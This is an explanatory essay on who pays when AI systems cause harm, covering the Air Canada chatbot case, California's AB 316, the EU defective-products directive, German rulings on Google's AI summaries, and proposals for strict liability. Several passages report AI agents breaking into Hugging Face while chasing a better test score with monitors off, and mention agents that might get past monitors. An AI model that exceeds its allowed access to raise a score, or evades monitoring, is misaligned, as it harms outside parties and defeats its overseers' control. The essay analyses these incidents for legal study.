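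Employers can often avoid liability when an employee does something unrelated to the job. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the same California law, says owners of "rogue" agents might similarly argue that the agents acted outside their duties. OpenAI could make this argument about the break-in at Hugging Face. But its agents were trying to score better on OpenAI's own test, so they were more like a delivery driver who speeds to finish a round on time than one who takes the van on holiday. Employers are usually liable for harm caused by that kind of speeding.

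### Blaming the machine in court

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame a machine, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the page with the correct policy.

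In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the passage reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the wording was the tribunal's.

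The decision is persuasive, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot gave a customer information about the airline's prices on the airline's own website. An agent that leaves its owner's systems and harms a stranger raises harder questions about foreseeability and control.

California's legislature passed AB 316 in September 2025 with no one opposed in the final votes, and the law has been in force since 1 January 2026. In civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no examples of a defendant who had won with this argument, so the law was mainly a precaution.

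The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators responded by adding a clause that preserves a defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

The maker of the navigation software in the invented case can therefore no longer escape liability by saying that the software chose to accelerate. The maker can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, that the crash would have happened anyway, or that the carmaker should have added a manual override.

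"The AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do" are different arguments, but a good lawyer can support both with the same facts. The legislative analysis on the CalMatters page suggests that the bill would prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly lets them present evidence of foreseeability. A defendant can therefore still put Matthias's argument to a California jury, but only as an argument about what people could have known.

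AB 316 also doesn't determine how the developer, integrator and deployer should divide the cost, whether software is a product, or how much testing is enough. The victim still has to prove every part of the claim. The bill removes only one defense. The Assembly committee was right that it doesn't change the basis of liability, contrary to TechNet's warning that it would create strict liability.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

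The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into their national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers. This settles for Europe a question that American courts have left open. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) adds that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

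A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer also remains responsible for software updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A maker of learning machines therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that the product was safe when it was released.

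Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
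- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption with evidence, but if it refuses to produce logs that a victim needs, it now risks losing the case.

One of the manufacturer's defences resembles Matthias's argument. Manufacturers don't have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer didn't know about it. The test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a defence that was valid at launch can fail after researchers publish the problem. If the defect is that the model guesses when a code is missing, it was easy to discover, even though nobody could have predicted each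 guess.

The directive protects people, not companies, and mainly covers injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. The care-home resident could use it because the robot hurt his shoulders. The underpaid customers could not, because they lost only money. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, so they couldn't either.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims who sue for negligence by making companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems and by letting courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore depend on the laws of individual member states.

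### Google's summaries before the German courts

One national court has already dealt with a claim by companies. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". People who ran that search saw an AI-generated summary above the results. It began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and it linked the publisher to unrelated companies. None of the pages it cited made that connection, and the first one listed didn't mention the publisher.

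LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these statements or risk a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Under earlier German case law, a search engine operator normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole internet. The court held that this protection didn't apply because Google's system had written a new text with its own structure and claims, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Google could also have compared the text with its sources.

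Google argued that users know they should check what an AI tells them. The judges replied that a false statement doesn't become acceptable because readers could check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. They also noticed a gap much like the ones philosophers describe. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false statements.

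The order was an interim injunction, which stops a statement but doesn't award damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. A claim for compensation would have raised further questions. Tech Times reported in June that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

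Other German courts have since taken both sides. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), by a German lawyer, describes a case in Aachen that followed the Munich reasoning. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google declined to act when he complained. On 24 September, the court banned the statements and remarked that Google would have found the doctor was right if it had put his objections to its own AI.

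A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It treated Google as an intermediary, reasoning that users understand the summaries to come from other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than reputation, which may partly explain the difference. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the issue in a further case, from Hamm.

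The Munich approach seems right for statements that no source made. When a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a newspaper, the Berlin court's view is more plausible, because the victim can sue the newspaper.

### Proposals for the most dangerous systems

Who pays has become a more urgent question in the United States because the White House prefers to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say existing law may not cover rogue agents. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the most important gaps concern the liability of model developers.

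Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes putting advanced AI in the same legal category as dynamite. This category covers activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and those who carry them out must pay for any resulting harm even if they took every precaution. Porcaro argues that advanced models belong in this category because their safeguards will always be imperfect. The company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it might then each be liable for the whole loss. Judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care required.

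In the earlier example, even with the confirmation step, the hosting company has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a 50-million-dollar loss, which is an expected loss of one million dollars a year. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss if the company has taken reasonable care. Strict liability would make the company pay, giving it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. It may also decide that some services are not worth offering.

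Porcaro admits that courts usually reserve this category for activities that threaten physical injury or damage to property, while AI agents have mostly stolen data and lost money. Courts also tend to exclude common activities, and many people now use AI. His main example, the break-in at Hugging Face, supports his proposal less than he suggests, because the doctrine exists for danger that remains after every precaution, and OpenAI had left its monitors off. Hugging Face could make a good case for negligence without any new category. The proposal would matter more if the monitors had been on and the agents had got past them. No legislature or court has adopted it so far, though Porcaro thinks states could.

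A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center looks to medieval English law on dogs. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain would classify an AI system by how much risk it poses and whether anyone can answer for it. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives their categories and examples:

| | Has an accountable owner | Has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
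| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

One analogy compares AI systems to animals. Owners of systems that resemble Pomeranians would correct the systems' mistakes and compensate victims. New York City's chatbot made such a mistake when it told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Systems that resemble pit bulls would need closer regulation. Among wild animals, people mostly tolerated foxes but exterminated wolves.

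The comparison usefully separates how dangerous an agent is from whether it has an owner, two things the word "rogue" tends to blur. But a company should still count as an agent's owner after it loses control of the agent. Farrar's article presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI built the agents, ran them and eventually identified them as its own. The common law would offer a better answer here, since someone who keeps a wild animal generally has to pay for the harm it does after it escapes. The wolf category fits agents whose owner nobody can find, but a rule about who should pay is of little use to their victims. The framework is an academic proposal and has no legal force.

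In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and would leave stronger state laws in place. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A liability rule like this would help the victims of the summer's break-ins because they would not have to find out which of OpenAI's managers knew what.

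It fits the refund agent less well. The model company didn't intend wrong refunds, but the software firm connected the model to a payment system without a check for unknown codes. If the developer always had to pay, integrators would have less reason to be careful. A developer that must compensate outsiders should therefore have a right to recover money from a careless integrator. As of 4 December 2026, neither this draft nor the other major federal proposals on advanced AI had become law.

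### The case against more liability

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a direct financial reason for companies to find risks and build protections before release. Critics doubt that the incentive will lead so directly to these precautions.

Companies most often object that liability would hold back innovation. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told California's legislators that AB 316 would bring a flood of lawsuits and discourage investment. This argument is weak by itself, because the harm costs the same whoever pays for it. A product that is profitable only when its victims bear their own losses may not be worth selling.

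A better version of the objection is based on benefits that the company can't charge for. Suppose a diagnostic system saves a hundred patients a year whom doctors would have lost, but loses five whom doctors would have saved. Its maker might have to pay in full for the five deaths, while hospitals pay it only a small part of what the hundred lives are worth. Strict liability could then keep the system off the market, even though it would save a net 95 lives a year. Negligence avoids much of this problem because a court can consider the benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

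Schneier's figures show how large the bills might be. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and tests found mistakes in about 10 per cent of its AI summaries, which Schneier calculates is 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The real number is lower because not every search produces a summary, and most mistakes harm nobody. But even a tiny fraction of these mistakes could lead to more lawsuits than any company could handle. Schneier would accept this if it forced Google to make serious errors rare.

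The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025), who reports this argument in *The Case for AI Liability*, disagrees. A large developer can employ lawyers in fifty states, while the kitchenware shop probably can't employ one. If the shop is jointly liable with a software firm that has gone bankrupt, it may have to pay the firm's share as well as its own. Hand's formula is easier on small firms, because a shop that can lose only 20,000 dollars in a night needn't buy a safeguard that costs 200,000.

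Insurance could turn an unpredictable loss into a regular payment, but insurers need to know what they are covering. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that opaque models with unpredictable failures make it hard for insurers to assess foreseeability and causation. Businesses that share a model could also all make claims at once. An insurer of a thousand shops can afford a few fires a year because the shops don't all burn down together. If they all use the same refund agent, one bad update could produce a thousand claims on the same day.

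Some losses are also larger than any company could pay. Suppose a developer with five billion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a 100-billion-dollar disaster. The developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 50 million dollars. It would have no financial reason to spend 100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would prevent one billion dollars of expected harm. Strict liability doesn't help here, because the developer still couldn't pay more than its five billion.

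American nuclear reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, and federal law limits their total liability. A similar fund for AI could pay victims more than a single developer could. But if careful and careless developers contributed the same amount, the fund would give them little reason to be careful. Regulators would still have to inspect the most dangerous systems before release, as they do with reactors.
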